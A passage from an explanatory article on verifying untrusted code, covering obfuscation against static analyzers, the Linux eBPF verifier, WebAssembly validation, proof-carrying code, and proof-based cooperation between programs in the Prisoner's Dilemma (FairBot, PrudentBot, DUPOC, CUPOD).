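To build it, Carpenter and Giacobazzi wrap a filter around an arbitrary program. If the input lies in the analyzer's description of the inputs, here [0, 10], the wrapper computes the original program's output but holds it back. It then runs the original on the real inputs for longer and longer, and keeps track of the smallest interval that contains the outputs found. Once the held-back output falls inside this interval, the wrapper returns it. If that never happens, the wrapper runs forever. In the example, the wrapped program never returns anything. On the real inputs, the wrapper gives the same result as the original.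 If the original was already locally complete, the wrapped program computes the same function.

This does not make arbitrary code analyzable. The wrapped program may compute a different function, which is acceptable only if inputs such as 7 really never arrive. Local completeness here also concerns the best possible description of a function, which no algorithm can compute in general. A real analyzer works through the code line by line, and it might lose even more precision on the new loop, which interprets another program. Carpenter and Giacobazzi mention automatic code repair as future work.

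Making a program locally incomplete is much easier. If the real inputs are 0 and 10 and the real outputs stay well below 100, the author only has to add the line "if x = 7, return 100" at the start.

### Why a hostile author cannot force a false "proved"

All of these methods make the analyzer less precise but leave it sound. A sound analyzer's guarantee covers every program it accepts, including programs written by people who have studied the analyzer.

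If a player defects on some input, a sound analyzer cannot output "proved" for "always cooperates", however the author writes the code. Each step of the analysis keeps every state that the instruction can produce, so the final description includes D. The author can add extra behaviors to the description but cannot remove any that really occur.

A lemma in *Analyzing Program Analyses* makes the same distinction. If everything in the analyzer's description has the required property, soundness alone guarantees that the program has it too. An alarm guarantees that the program lacks the property only if the analysis is complete for that program. Obfuscation destroys completeness, so alarms are less informative, but a "proved" result remains as reliable as before.

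If a gate accepts only programs with the verdict "proved", a hostile author can make it refuse harmless code but cannot make it accept harmful code. This depends on three assumptions:

1. **The analyzer has no bugs that affect soundness.** The proof of soundness is about an algorithm. A mistake in the software could drop a state that a program can really reach, and a hostile author can search for such mistakes.
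2. **The property is the right one.** A proof that a player cooperates on short inputs does not rule out defection on longer ones. The facts that the analyzer takes for granted matter too. Airbus engineers could tell Astrée the range of each sensor, but a gate should not let a hostile author supply such facts.
3. **The code that runs is the code that the reader analyzed.** The proof does not cover code that the program downloads later.

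### What changes if the analyzer is unsound

The argument follows a run one instruction at a time, so it fails as soon as the analyzer ignores something that an instruction does. For example, if the analyzer ignores JavaScript's eval, which runs text as code, a hostile author can submit this player:

```
move = "C"
eval(decode(s))
return move
```

Here s is scrambled text that decodes to the instruction move = "D", so the player always defects. But the analyzer ignores the second line, so it treats move as still "C" and outputs "proved" for "always cooperates".

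An analyzer's good record on ordinary code does not protect the reader from a hostile author. If the analyzer wrongly outputs "proved" for only one in 10,000 honest programs, the author still needs just one program that the analyzer gets wrong, and can write it on purpose. Similarly, if an analyzer follows each loop for only ten passes, the author can put the defection in the eleventh.

Unsound methods can still help a reader find evidence against a program. De Sutter points out that reverse engineers use any analysis that gets them what they want, including running the program. This covers only the runs they try, but if the program defects in one of them, the reader knows that it can defect.

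## Accepting only programs from a restricted class

A hostile author can always make a sound analyzer for arbitrary code return "unknown". A gate can instead accept only programs from a class in which the question is easy to answer, and reject all others without analyzing them further.

### Languages in which every program stops

One way to define such a class is to design a total language, meaning one in which every program halts. Tennenholtz's loop-free programs form one such language. A less restrictive total language also allows loops, as long as the number of passes through each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Accepting a program then only requires checking that its text follows the rules of the language.

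Some useful programs can't be written in a total language, where every program stops. Suppose a computer lists all of the language's programs that turn one number into another, and let f be the function that runs the n-th program on input n and adds 1 to the result. f always gives an answer, because every program on the list stops. But no program on the list computes f, since the k-th program and f differ on input k. This means nobody can write an interpreter for the language in the language itself, because adding 1 to the interpreter's result would give f. So in a program game, a player written in a total language can't predict every opponent in the same language by running it.

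A total language also guarantees only that programs stop. An author can write the earlier player *v* with such loops, so whether a program always cooperates is still undecidable. A gate that checks for more than stopping needs tighter limits.

### What the Linux eBPF verifier accepts

eBPF is a system for loading small programs into the kernel, the core of Linux, where they filter network traffic or monitor the machine. They run as machine code with the kernel's own privileges, so a mistake could crash the whole computer. Before the kernel runs such a program, a component called the verifier checks it.

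Developers usually write the program in C or Rust, and a compiler turns it into eBPF bytecode, which has a simple instruction set and eleven registers. The verifier works only on the bytecode. eBPF Docs' *Verifier* lists some of the rules. A program must stop, release any lock it holds, and never read memory that it has not filled in. A network program must also stay within the packet it is processing.

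The kernel also sets size limits. According to *BPF Design Q&A* in the Linux kernel documentation, a program from an unprivileged user can have at most 4,096 instructions, and every program gets 512 bytes of stack, its working memory. The verifier simulates at most 1 million instructions per program. Before Linux 5.3, it rejected every loop. It now accepts a loop that it can simulate pass by pass to the end, so 100 passes through 20 instructions use up at least 2,000 of the million.

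During the simulation, the verifier records what each register contains. *eBPF verifier* in the Linux kernel documentation gives the example of a program that reads two bytes from a network packet:

```
if data + 14 > data_end then return 0
read the 2 bytes at data + 12
```

Here *data* and *data_end* are the addresses where the packet starts and ends. If the program gets past the first line, the packet has at least 14 bytes, and the verifier records this. The second line reads bytes 12 and 13, counting from 0, so it is safe. Without the first line the verifier would reject the program, even if every packet on that network were much longer.

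The verifier uses abstract interpretation for ordinary numbers. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes the verifier's five abstract domains. Four are intervals, for signed and unsigned numbers of 32 and 64 bits. The fifth records which bits are known. For example, the pattern 01x0, whose third bit is unknown, stands for 4 or 6.

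### Following every path

An interval analyzer like the one described earlier joins its results when two branches meet. The eBPF verifier instead follows each branch separately to the end of the program. This keeps the precision that a join would lose, but a program with n independent tests in a row has 2ⁿ paths.

The verifier saves work by pruning. If it reaches an instruction in a state that an earlier, successful visit to that instruction already covered, the rest of the path is safe and the verifier can skip it. *Making Sense of State Pruning*, a 2025 talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference, works through a six-instruction program in which the second instruction can jump over the third. Checking both paths in full takes nine simulated instructions, but six are enough if the state after the jump is already covered.

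Pruning fails when every path produces a different state. Vishwanathan and colleagues built programs in which each of a series of tests may set one more bit of a register. With 16 tests, the verifier simulated 393,224 instructions. With 18, it reached its limit of one million instructions and rejected the program. It accepted a three-instruction loop with 50,000 iterations but not with 350,000. All of this code was harmless, and none of it could run, because it came after a condition that was never true.

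The verifier missed this because it does not always compare its domains. Suppose the interval for a register is [1, 5] and its bit pattern allows only multiples of 8. No number satisfies both, so the program can never reach that point, but the verifier may continue as if it could. Vishwanathan and colleagues added a quick test that detects every such contradiction between the five domains. With it, the verifier finished both kinds of program after 10 instructions, and checking took only 1.48% longer on average across existing test programs. Linux has adopted the test's central operation.

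### How often the verifier refuses safe programs

The verifier either lets the program load or returns an error with a log of its simulation. The error does not show whether the program is unsafe or the verifier merely failed to prove it safe. The kernel documentation says that the only way to find out whether a program will pass is to try to load it.

It is hard to measure how often the verifier rejects safe code, because developers rewrite a rejected program until it passes, and only the final version remains in use. Researchers have instead studied the rejections that developers reported or worked around.

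Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, collected 936 candidate cases from online questions, bug reports, fixes and the kernel's own tests. They could reproduce 235 of the refusals on a recent kernel. In 191 cases the program had a bug. The other 44, or 19%, had correct source code:

| Where the fix was needed | Refusals of correct source code |
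|---|---|
| Compiler | 18 |
| Environment, such as a wrong configuration | 14 |
| Verifier | 12 |

In the compiler cases, the source code was fine, but the compiler turned it into bytecode that the verifier could not prove safe. The 19% is a share of collected refusals, so it does not measure what share of safe programs the verifier refuses.

*Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) identifies 72 changes in the histories of three popular eBPF projects that developers made only because the verifier refused a safe program. The most common reason, behind 27 of the changes, was that the program exceeded the verifier's limits. For example, BMC, which speeds up a widely used data cache, conceptually needs two eBPF programs, but its developers had to split it into seven. In an experiment reported in the patch proposal *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*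 (Sun, 2025), 403 of 512 refused programs passed once their developers could supply proofs, although many of the refusals in Sun's wider collection were similar.

Vishwanathan and colleagues wrote five more safe programs that the verifier refuses. Each contains a branch that can never run but would break a rule if it did, for example by writing outside the stack. With their new test, the verifier accepts all five. The old and new versions gave the same verdicts on 5,563 existing test cases, but those cases are programs that already pass and programs that the verifier is supposed to refuse, so the result is little evidence of how common the problem is.

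A false refusal can do serious damage. In one incident that Vishwanathan and colleagues cite, the verifier refused valid programs from the networking software Cilium after a machine restarted, and an entire cluster of servers lost its network connections.

### WebAssembly and Java

By default, Linux no longer lets unprivileged users load eBPF programs. The commit that changed this, which Nexedi mirrors, mentions Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit how processors execute code ahead of time. Attackers have also exploited bugs in the verifier. Jia and colleagues write that eBPF is now meant to stop trusted authors' mistakes from crashing the kernel, and no longer to stop malicious attacks.

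Web browsers still run code from strangers all the time, using a much simpler check. W3C's *Introduction* (2025) to WebAssembly, a code format for browsers and other environments, describes a validation step that takes a single pass through the code. The validator tracks the types of values, such as "32-bit integer", but not the values themselves. In WebAssembly's *Validation Algorithm*, the validator keeps these types on a stack. To check an addition of two 32-bit integers, it removes two types from the stack, checks that both are "32-bit integer", and puts one back.

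Each loop declares the types it expects at the start, and a jump back to the start must supply the same types. Checking the body once therefore covers any number of iterations. The algorithm accepts exactly the programs that follow the typing rules, so it never returns "unknown".

WebAssembly validation proves less than the eBPF verifier does. WebAssembly's *Type Soundness* guarantees that a valid program applies every instruction to values of the right type and touches only its own memory, but the program may still run forever or trap (abort with an error). WebAssembly checks memory bounds while the program runs and traps if an access falls outside them. An eBPF program needs no such check, because the verifier has already proved that the access is safe.

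Even this simple validator rejects some harmless code. For example, it rejects a program that adds a 32-bit integer to a 64-bit one in a branch that never runs, because it does not check whether the branch can run. This rarely matters, since compilers can produce code that follows the rules.

Java works similarly. Its virtual machine, which runs compiled Java programs, has to check them itself because a file could come from a trustworthy compiler or from an adversary, according to The Java Virtual Machine Specification's *Verification of class Files*. Coglio notes that Java, too, leaves checks such as array bounds to run time.

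### Why the restriction also binds hostile authors

If a hostile author tries the obfuscation tricks from the previous section against the eBPF verifier, the program never runs. The verifier refuses a program that puts a forbidden instruction behind an opaque predicate. It also refuses one that hides its behavior in a maze of branches, because the check reaches its limit of one million instructions before finishing.

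The kernel does not need to determine whether the author was hostile. Vishwanathan and colleagues point out that ordinary compilers often produce branches that can never run, and their five safe programs look just like the first trick. Honest and hostile authors have the same problem, and whoever wants the program to run has to solve it. The kernel can leave this to them because it works without any particular extension.

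A hostile author can still write a program that fits the class but does harm the rules do not cover. An eBPF firewall that drops every packet can pass the verifier, and a valid WebAssembly program can waste a visitor's battery in an endless loop. A host can limit some of this harm in other ways, such as by withholding access to files, because a WebAssembly program can affect its surroundings only through functions the host provides.

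### Modal agents

The same idea works in program games. Barasz and colleagues define a class of players, called modal agents, for which a computer can always work out how any two will play against each other.

The simplest examples are CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and DefectBot, which always defects. The more interesting ones look for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs:

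```
FairBot cooperates with X exactly when
    PA proves "X cooperates with FairBot"

PrudentBot cooperates with X exactly when
    PA proves "X cooperates with PrudentBot", and
    PA proves "if PA is consistent, X defects against DefectBot"
```

FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable, assuming that PA proves only true statements. But FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, when it could get 5 by defecting. PrudentBot's second condition avoids this by making it cooperate only with players that would not cooperate with a defector.

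A modal agent's move may depend only on what PA can prove about how its opponent plays against it and against simpler modal agents. It can't depend on how the opponent's code is written, so the exact-copy agent is not a modal agent. Two FairBots written in different programming languages cooperate with each other. Rice's theorem prevented Nakayama from getting this kind of recognition for arbitrary programs.

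FairBot cooperates when it plays itself, although mutual defection also seems consistent with its definition. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", then PA also proves S. Let S be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, a proof of S makes FairBot cooperate, so PA proves "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S, and both players cooperate.

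### A match between FairBot and PrudentBot

When FairBot plays PrudentBot, each player's move depends on what PA proves about the other. We can find the outcome without searching for proofs by using Kripke semantics, a method from modal logic. We calculate whether each statement is true at stage 0, stage 1, stage 2 and so on, counting "PA proves S" as true at a stage if S was true at every earlier stage. The values eventually stop changing, and the final values give the players' actual moves.

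| Stage | Is PA consistent? | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against PrudentBot | PrudentBot against FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | C | C | C |
| 1 | Yes | D | C | C |
| 2 and later | Yes | D | C | C |

**Stage 0** has no earlier stages, so every claim of the form "PA proves S" counts as true. At this stage, FairBot and PrudentBot therefore cooperate with everyone, and PA counts as inconsistent because "PA proves 0 = 1" is true too.

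At stage 1, only the results from stage 0 matter. "0 = 1" was false at stage 0, so PA now counts as consistent. DefectBot defected, so FairBot now defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperated with each other, so FairBot's condition and PrudentBot's first condition hold. PrudentBot's second condition requires "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" to have been true at stage 0, and it was, because PA counted as inconsistent there. FairBot and PrudentBot therefore cooperate with each other again.

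**At stage 2**, the same statement must also have been true at stage 1. It was, because FairBot defected against DefectBot. No "PA proves" claim has changed since stage 1, so none will change later. The players cooperate, and each gets 3.

The method always finishes. Once S has been false at some stage, "PA proves S" is false at all later ones, so each claim can change only once, from true to false. If no claim changes from one stage to the next, none will change after that. With k different claims, the values are final by stage k.

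PrudentBot cooperates with CooperateBot at stages 0 and 1. It defects from stage 2 on because the statement "if PA is consistent, CooperateBot defects against DefectBot" is false at stage 1.

The words "if PA is consistent" are essential. Without them, PrudentBot would need a proof that FairBot defects against DefectBot. That statement is false at stage 0, so PrudentBot would defect from stage 1 on, and FairBot would defect from stage 2 on. In terms of proofs, FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA cannot prove that no such proof exists without the added assumption that PA is consistent.

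### The limits of modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot are idealized. FairBot defects only if there is no proof that its opponent cooperates, and a search through infinitely many proofs can never establish that none exists. Against another modal agent, a computer can use the stages instead. Against arbitrary programs, a real player has to limit the length of the proofs it searches, as DUPOC(k) does. Barasz and colleagues note that their results carry over to such players if the limit is high enough, but that the computations might be intractably long.

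Even within the class, two players can fail to cooperate when both would do better by cooperating. Barasz and colleagues describe WaitFairBot, which looks like a defector up to some stage K and then behaves like FairBot. If K is large enough, any modal agent that defects against DefectBot has settled on defection by then, so the two never reach mutual cooperation. No modal agent is best against all others, because for any two that behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

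The players also have to agree on the class in advance. A reader needs the opponent's formula to calculate the stages, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like a given modal agent. The rules of the game could require everyone to submit a formula, much as Linux requires eBPF bytecode.

Without such a rule, a player that is safe within the class may be exploitable by programs outside it. JustBot, another agent from the same paper, cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because it behaves like FairBot and modal agents respond only to behavior. But a program outside the class can check for FairBot's exact source code, cooperate if it matches, and defect against every other program. JustBot cooperates with this program and gets 0.

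## Making the author supply the proof

The eBPF verifier sometimes rejects a safe program because it cannot prove that the program is safe. The author may know why it is safe. A gate can use this knowledge by requiring a certificate, which is a proof or other evidence that the receiver only has to check.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed this for code that strangers want to run inside an operating system kernel. Their method, proof-carrying code, has four steps:

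1. The receiver publishes a safety policy. It contains the facts that an author may assume when the program starts, the permitted rules of proof, and a procedure that turns any program into a logical formula. The formula states that if those facts hold, the program never does anything forbidden.
2. The author writes a program, computes its formula and proves it.
3. The author sends the program together with the proof.
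4. The receiver computes the formula again from the program that arrived. It then checks that every step of the proof follows the rules and that the proof ends in this formula.

If the check succeeds, the receiver can run the program at full speed without checking anything else.

In one example, a kernel keeps a table with a tag and a number for each user. A user's code may read both, but may change the number only if the tag is not 0. Necula and Lee wrote seven machine instructions that add 1 to the number if the tag permits it. The formula for this program includes the condition "if the tag is not 0, the program may write to the number", which follows directly from the policy. If someone deletes the tag test, the condition becomes "the program may write to the number", whatever the tag is. Neither the old proof nor any other can prove this, so the kernel rejects the program.

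### A certificate for a loop

For a program with loops, the hard part is usually to find a loop invariant, a statement that is true every time the program reaches the loop test. Take program Q from earlier, followed by a division:

```
x := 10
while x > 1 do x := x - 2
y := 100 / (x - 1)
```

As described earlier, interval analysis raises a false alarm here. The author knows that x is always even, and can send the invariant "x is even and at least 0". The checker then has three things to verify:

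- **On entry:** x is 10, which is even and at least 0.
- **After each pass:** if x is even and greater than 1, it is at least 2, so x − 2 is even and at least 0.
- **After the loop:** x is even, at least 0 and not greater than 1, so it is 0. The divisor is −1.

The checker needs rules for reasoning about even numbers, but it does not have to discover that evenness matters. It also checks the loop body only once, however many times the body runs.

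An invariant is easy to get slightly wrong. Nishimura (2025), in *Towards Practical Program Verification for the Linux Kernel*, shows a loop that runs while i ≤ 10 and adds 1 to i on each pass. The invariant on the slide includes 0 ≤ i ≤ 10, but the last pass raises i to 11, so a checker would reject it. Nishimura calls writing an invariant for every loop a potential "major stumbling block".

### Why a false proof does not help

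Suppose a hostile author changes the first line of the example to x := 9. Now x ends at 1, and the program divides by 0. The old certificate fails on entry, because 9 is odd. The author could send "x is odd and at least 1" instead. This holds on entry and after each pass, but after the loop it gives x = 1, so the proof that the divisor is not 0 fails.

No other invariant works either. Any invariant that passes the first two checks holds in every state that occurs at the loop test, including x = 1, and that state makes the third check fail.

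The receiver therefore does not need to trust or even identify the author. Necula and Lee contrast this with digital signatures, which show where a program came from but not whether it is safe. As with the eBPF verifier, the author has to deal with the effects of any obfuscation. An author who puts forbidden code behind an opaque predicate has to prove that the code never runs, which is impossible if it does run.

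False refusals remain possible, because some programs have the required property but no certificate. The earlier player *v* cooperates on every input exactly when a program *a* never halts on an input *i*. If every such player had a certificate, a computer could try all possible certificates and list every program that never halts, which is impossible. An author who cannot find a proof can often change the program. For example, adding "if x = 1 then stop" before the division makes the proof easy, but the program must then make one extra test whenever it runs.

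### The cost of checking and the cost of proving

Necula and Lee's proof checker was about five pages of C code. They tested it on four packet filters, small programs that decide which network packets an application receives. The filters had 8 to 47 instructions, and checking each proof took 0.8 to 2.4 milliseconds. Once checked, the filters ran about ten times as fast as equivalent ones for the Berkeley Packet Filter, eBPF's predecessor, which checked memory accesses during every run. After 1,200 packets, or about a second of traffic on their network, one filter had saved more time than checking its proof had taken.

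Proofs took more work to produce. Necula and Lee used a theorem prover that they called a toy. It needed 5 to 10 seconds per filter, and sometimes got stuck until a programmer added a fact about arithmetic. It could not find loop invariants, so they wrote one by hand for a 39-instruction checksum routine.

Proofs can also become exponentially long when a program has many tests in a row, for the same reason that the eBPF verifier can run out of steps. The author can prevent some of this growth by stating invariants between the tests, so that the checker can treat each piece as a separate program.

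### Certificates for eBPF programs

A talk at the 2021 Linux Plumbers Conference proposed bringing this method to eBPF. Applications would supply safety proofs, and most of the verifier's complexity would move out of the kernel. BCF (eBPF Certificate Framework), which Sun proposed for Linux in November 2025, is less radical. It keeps the existing verifier and requires a proof only when the verifier cannot proceed on its own.

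One of Sun's examples does roughly the following:

```
x := a random 32-bit number
if x < 0 then x := -1 else x := 0
x := x AND -134
if x < 0 and x = -136 then read a register that was never filled
```

AND compares two numbers bit by bit and keeps a 1 only where both have one. After the third line, x is either −134 or 0, so the forbidden read never happens. But the verifier tracks only intervals and bit patterns. Every bit that is 1 in −136 is also 1 in −134, so the verifier cannot rule out −136 and rejects the program.

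With BCF, the kernel instead writes down the exact calculation along this path and has a program outside the kernel determine whether x can be both negative and equal to −136. A solver there finds that it cannot and returns a 715-step proof. The kernel checks the steps, drops the impossible path and continues its analysis.

The kernel relies on a checker of about 5,000 lines, so it does not have to trust the solver, which has over 500,000. The checker reads the proof once and compares each step with a list of 50 rules. Proofs in Sun's tests ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took less than about three seconds to check.

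The 512 refused programs, of which BCF accepted 403, were not a random sample of the false refusals that developers encounter. Sun told the kernel developer Alexei Starovoitov that the collection began with 1,588 files, some compiled from the same source code with different settings. Sun kept only those that led the verifier through different analyses.

Some of these refusals would be hard to prevent with small improvements to the verifier. In one case Sun analyzed by hand, a program checked that one copy of a number was at most 499, then used another copy as a position in a 501-byte table. The verifier had lost the connection between the two copies.

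BCF adds a checker to the kernel and keeps the old verifier, so more code has to be correct. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a design closer to the original idea. A tool outside the kernel finds the loop invariants and sends them with the program. The kernel checks that each invariant holds on entry, still holds after each pass through the loop, and guarantees that every memory access is safe, as in the example with program Q. A prototype handles some eBPF programs with loops, and early results suggest it does particularly well on larger programs where the current verifier has to explore many paths.

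These projects differ in who has to find the invariants. *VEP* (Wu, Feng and colleagues) lets programmers annotate their C code, and a special compiler carries the annotations into the bytecode. *A Flow-Sensitive Refinement Type System for Verifying eBPF Programs* (Hamza and Zavalia, 2025) infers the certificates automatically and needs annotations only when inference fails.

### Supplying the proof of cooperation

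The simplest version of the agent DUPOC(k) looks for a proof of cooperation by trying every string of up to k characters in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With 100 possible characters, there are 10¹⁰⁰ strings of 50 characters, and a proof about a program is likely to be much longer. Duclaux and colleagues call this search computationally impractical, and determine match results by proving theorems about the agents instead of running them.

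Critch and colleagues point out that the agents could try the right proof first. For large k, a proof based on a bounded version of Löb's theorem shows that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate. If both agents have this proof at the top of their lists, they can check it and cooperate within a fraction of a second. The theorem still applies because it does not depend on the order in which the agents try the strings.

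This saves time only if the proof works. Against a defector, DUPOC(k) still has to try every string of up to k characters before it defects. A reader that checked only the supplied proof could defect as soon as that proof failed, but the argument for cooperation would not cover it, because that argument relies on each agent finding any proof of at most k characters that exists. The designer would have to show separately that two such readers cooperate.

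Timing is also a problem. An operating system publishes its policy before anyone writes a program for it, whereas players in a program game submit their programs without seeing each other's. An author therefore cannot prove "my program cooperates with yours" without knowing the opponent's program. The author can instead prepare proofs for opponents that seem likely, such as DUPOC(k), or prove that the program cooperates with every member of some class.

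Even two versions of DUPOC(k) may need different proofs if their authors implemented them differently. Critch and colleagues say that allowing more variation in the implementation makes verification slower. They conjecture that two such agents could cooperate on an ordinary computer with a smarter search, but leave open how much their code could differ.

### Who chooses the rules

In proof-carrying code, the receiver alone decides which proofs to accept. In a program game, each player is both an author and a reader, so each must be able to write proofs that the other accepts. The players can use different programming languages, but they need a common proof language or a way to translate between their proof languages.

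Critch and colleagues only listed properties that the proof system should have. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, Peano Arithmetic with two extra symbols for C and D, and defined the length of a proof as the number of symbols in it. Without such a convention, two players who both use "k = 1,000,000" may be searching through different sets of proofs.

Necula and Lee suggest that an author could also propose a new policy, which the receiver would accept after checking that it guarantees some basic notion of safety. The receiver needs this veto because a hostile author who could add any axiom could add "0 = 1" and use it to prove that a defector cooperates.

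Rules are hard to maintain even when everyone has the same aim. Fink calls the shared safety policy a central design problem for eBPF. The policy has to cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource the kernel manages, and it has to change whenever they do.

### Proofs written by AI

AI has made long machine-checked proofs much easier to write. Duclaux and colleagues used Lean for their November 2026 paper. Lean is a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, checks every proof. Their work on program games runs to about 159,000 lines and 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of it over about two months.

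The largest part, 96,000 lines, shows that the proof system can verify its own proofs using limited resources. Critch and colleagues had assumed a stronger version of this. The project recorded changes to this part on only five days.

Nobody has to read all these lines to trust the results, because Lean's kernel checks the proofs no matter who wrote them. But people have to read the definitions, since a correct proof about the wrong definition is useless. Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that all the results depend on, including what counts as a proof, how to measure its length and what it means for a program to play an action. They designed the definitions, the theorem statements and the overall structure themselves.

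The evidence on large, ordinary software is older and less impressive. *Stepwise* (He, Li and colleagues, March 2026) says that building large proofs about critical systems "remains highly manual", and proposes a method that combines language models with conventional proof search. *Preguss* (2025) identifies another difficulty, inferring specifications that span several of a program's procedures. Both papers appeared before the Claude models that Duclaux and colleagues cite, so they may understate what AI can now do.

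Even with better provers, people must still decide what to prove. The policy for Necula and Lee's packet filters was short. It restricted which memory a filter could read and write, allowed only forward jumps and protected certain registers, but it did not specify which packets a filter should accept. For Duclaux and colleagues, "cooperates" is also simple to define, because their programs only output C or D.

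Tennenholtz's software agents, which decide whether to open private disk space to the public, would need a much longer definition of cooperation. It would have to specify how much space an agent must open, for how long and at what speed, and whether the owner may delete other people's files. An AI system might prove that an agent satisfies a given definition, but the proof would give neither player a reason to cooperate until both had agreed on that definition.

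## Acting on the answer "unknown"

Often nobody supplies a proof and the reader cannot find one. The Linux kernel can then reject the program, but a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma must still choose C or D. The player's default is the move it makes when its analysis ends in "unknown".

Critch and colleagues describe two agents with opposite defaults:

```
DUPOC(k), reading opponent X:
    search for a proof of at most k characters that
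        "X cooperates with DUPOC(k)"
    if the search succeeds then return C else return D

CUPOD(k), reading opponent X:
    search for a proof of at most k characters that
        "X defects against CUPOD(k)"
    if the search succeeds then return D else return C
```

DUPOC(k) is FairBot with a limit on the length of proofs. CUPOD(k) gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt.

### Whom each default protects

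No opponent can exploit DUPOC(k) if its proof checker is sound. DUPOC(k) cooperates with an opponent X only after finding a proof that X cooperates with DUPOC(k). Everything a sound checker accepts is true, so X cooperates whenever DUPOC(k) does. DUPOC(k) therefore never gets 0, whatever k is and however X is written. Obfuscation can only make the proof search fail, and then DUPOC(k) defects and gets at least 1.

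The same argument, with C and D exchanged, shows that CUPOD(k) never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it. Its default therefore protects the opponent, whereas DUPOC's default protects DUPOC itself.

CUPOD is easy to exploit. Critch and colleagues give the example of CUPOD(10) against DefectBot. DefectBot always defects, but no proof of this fits in 10 characters, so CUPOD(10) cooperates and gets 0. CUPOD(10⁹) finds a proof and defects.

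If k is larger, a hostile author just needs a longer program. In the proof system of Duclaux and colleagues, a proof is at least as long as the sentence it proves, and a sentence about a program has to include an encoding of that program. A program can return D in every case but contain so much useless code that its encoding is longer than k symbols. No proof that it defects can then fit into k symbols, so CUPOD(k) cooperates and gets 0, while the defector gets 5. The author does not have to hide the defection, and a person might see at a glance that every branch returns D.

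### What two copies do

DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself only if it finds a proof that DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k). If k is large enough, both agents find such a proof and cooperate. The condition looks circular because the proof would seem to have to contain a proof about a proof, and so on forever, so that both searches fail and both agents defect. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, and around 95% expected this outcome.

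The reason is the parametric bounded Löb theorem, a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Critch first posted it in 2016, and the journal version is Critch (2019), *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k, and suppose the proof system can prove the following for every k above some number:

*If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true.*

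The theorem states that p(k) then really does have a proof of at most k characters, for every sufficiently large k.

Let p(k) be the sentence "DUPOC(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". As with FairBot, if the search can find a proof of p(k), then p(k) is true, and the proof system can verify this implication from the source code. By the theorem, for large k there is a proof of p(k) short enough for the search to find, so both agents find it and cooperate.

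For two CUPODs, let p(k) be the statement "CUPOD(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". If p(k) has a short enough proof, the search finds it and the agent defects. By the same theorem, such a proof exists, so both agents defect. The agent that gives others the benefit of the doubt therefore gets 1 against itself, while the suspicious agent gets 3 against itself.

The proof of the theorem avoids the infinite regress by using a sentence that refers to itself. Let m be a length limit that grows with k, but much more slowly. Logicians have a standard method for constructing a sentence G that states:

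*If G has a proof of at most m characters, then both DUPOCs cooperate.*

The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose G has a proof of at most m characters. We can write out a check of that proof, which proves that G has such a proof. Together with G itself, this implies that both agents cooperate. So "both cooperate" has a proof too. It is longer than m characters, but it fits into k characters if m is small enough compared with k.
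2. If "both cooperate" has a proof of at most k characters, both agents find it and cooperate.
3. By steps 1 and 2, if G has a proof of at most m characters, then both agents cooperate. This is exactly what G states, so we have just proved G.
4. Our proof of G is the same for every k, except that it has to mention the number k, which takes only about log k digits. For large k, it therefore fits into m characters. By steps 1 and 2, both agents cooperate.

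Critch and colleagues assumed that the length of the check in step 1 is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the original proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound for their system, a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is still enough, because m can grow so slowly that even its 16th power is eventually far smaller than k.

"Eventually" may mean a very large k, though. The proof of G must at least contain k, which takes log₂ k binary digits. Even if it contained nothing else, and ignoring constants, the bound would guarantee that the check fits only when (log₂ k)¹⁶ is smaller than k, which requires a k of more than 10³². The agents might start cooperating at a much smaller k. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists the size of the threshold as an open problem and suggests starting with two specific agents in a weak proof system and computing the smallest k at which they cooperate.

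A newer argument avoids the self-referential sentence, but applies to agents with a slightly different rule. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls a group trustworthy if a proof that everyone in it cooperates would lead everyone to cooperate. Suppose the members cooperate whenever they can prove that the group is trustworthy. If they can prove that everyone cooperates, they can also prove that the group is trustworthy, since a group whose members all cooperate is trustworthy by definition. A proof that everyone cooperates would therefore lead them all to cooperate, which means that the group is trustworthy. The members can prove this by the same argument, so they cooperate.

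### DUPOC against CUPOD

Critch and colleagues conjectured that, for large k, DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k) while CUPOD(k) cooperates, but they could not prove it. The two agents look like mirror images, but an argument from symmetry was difficult because the proof checker inside both agents might not treat C and D alike.

Duclaux and colleagues solved this in November 2026 with a proof system that treats C and D alike. Its axioms state that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without stating which. Exchanging C and D throughout a valid proof therefore gives another valid proof of the same length.

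DUPOC(k) searches for a proof of "CUPOD(k) cooperates with DUPOC(k)". Swapping cooperation and defection turns each agent into the other, so this sentence becomes "DUPOC(k) defects against CUPOD(k)". CUPOD(k) searches for a proof of that second sentence, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

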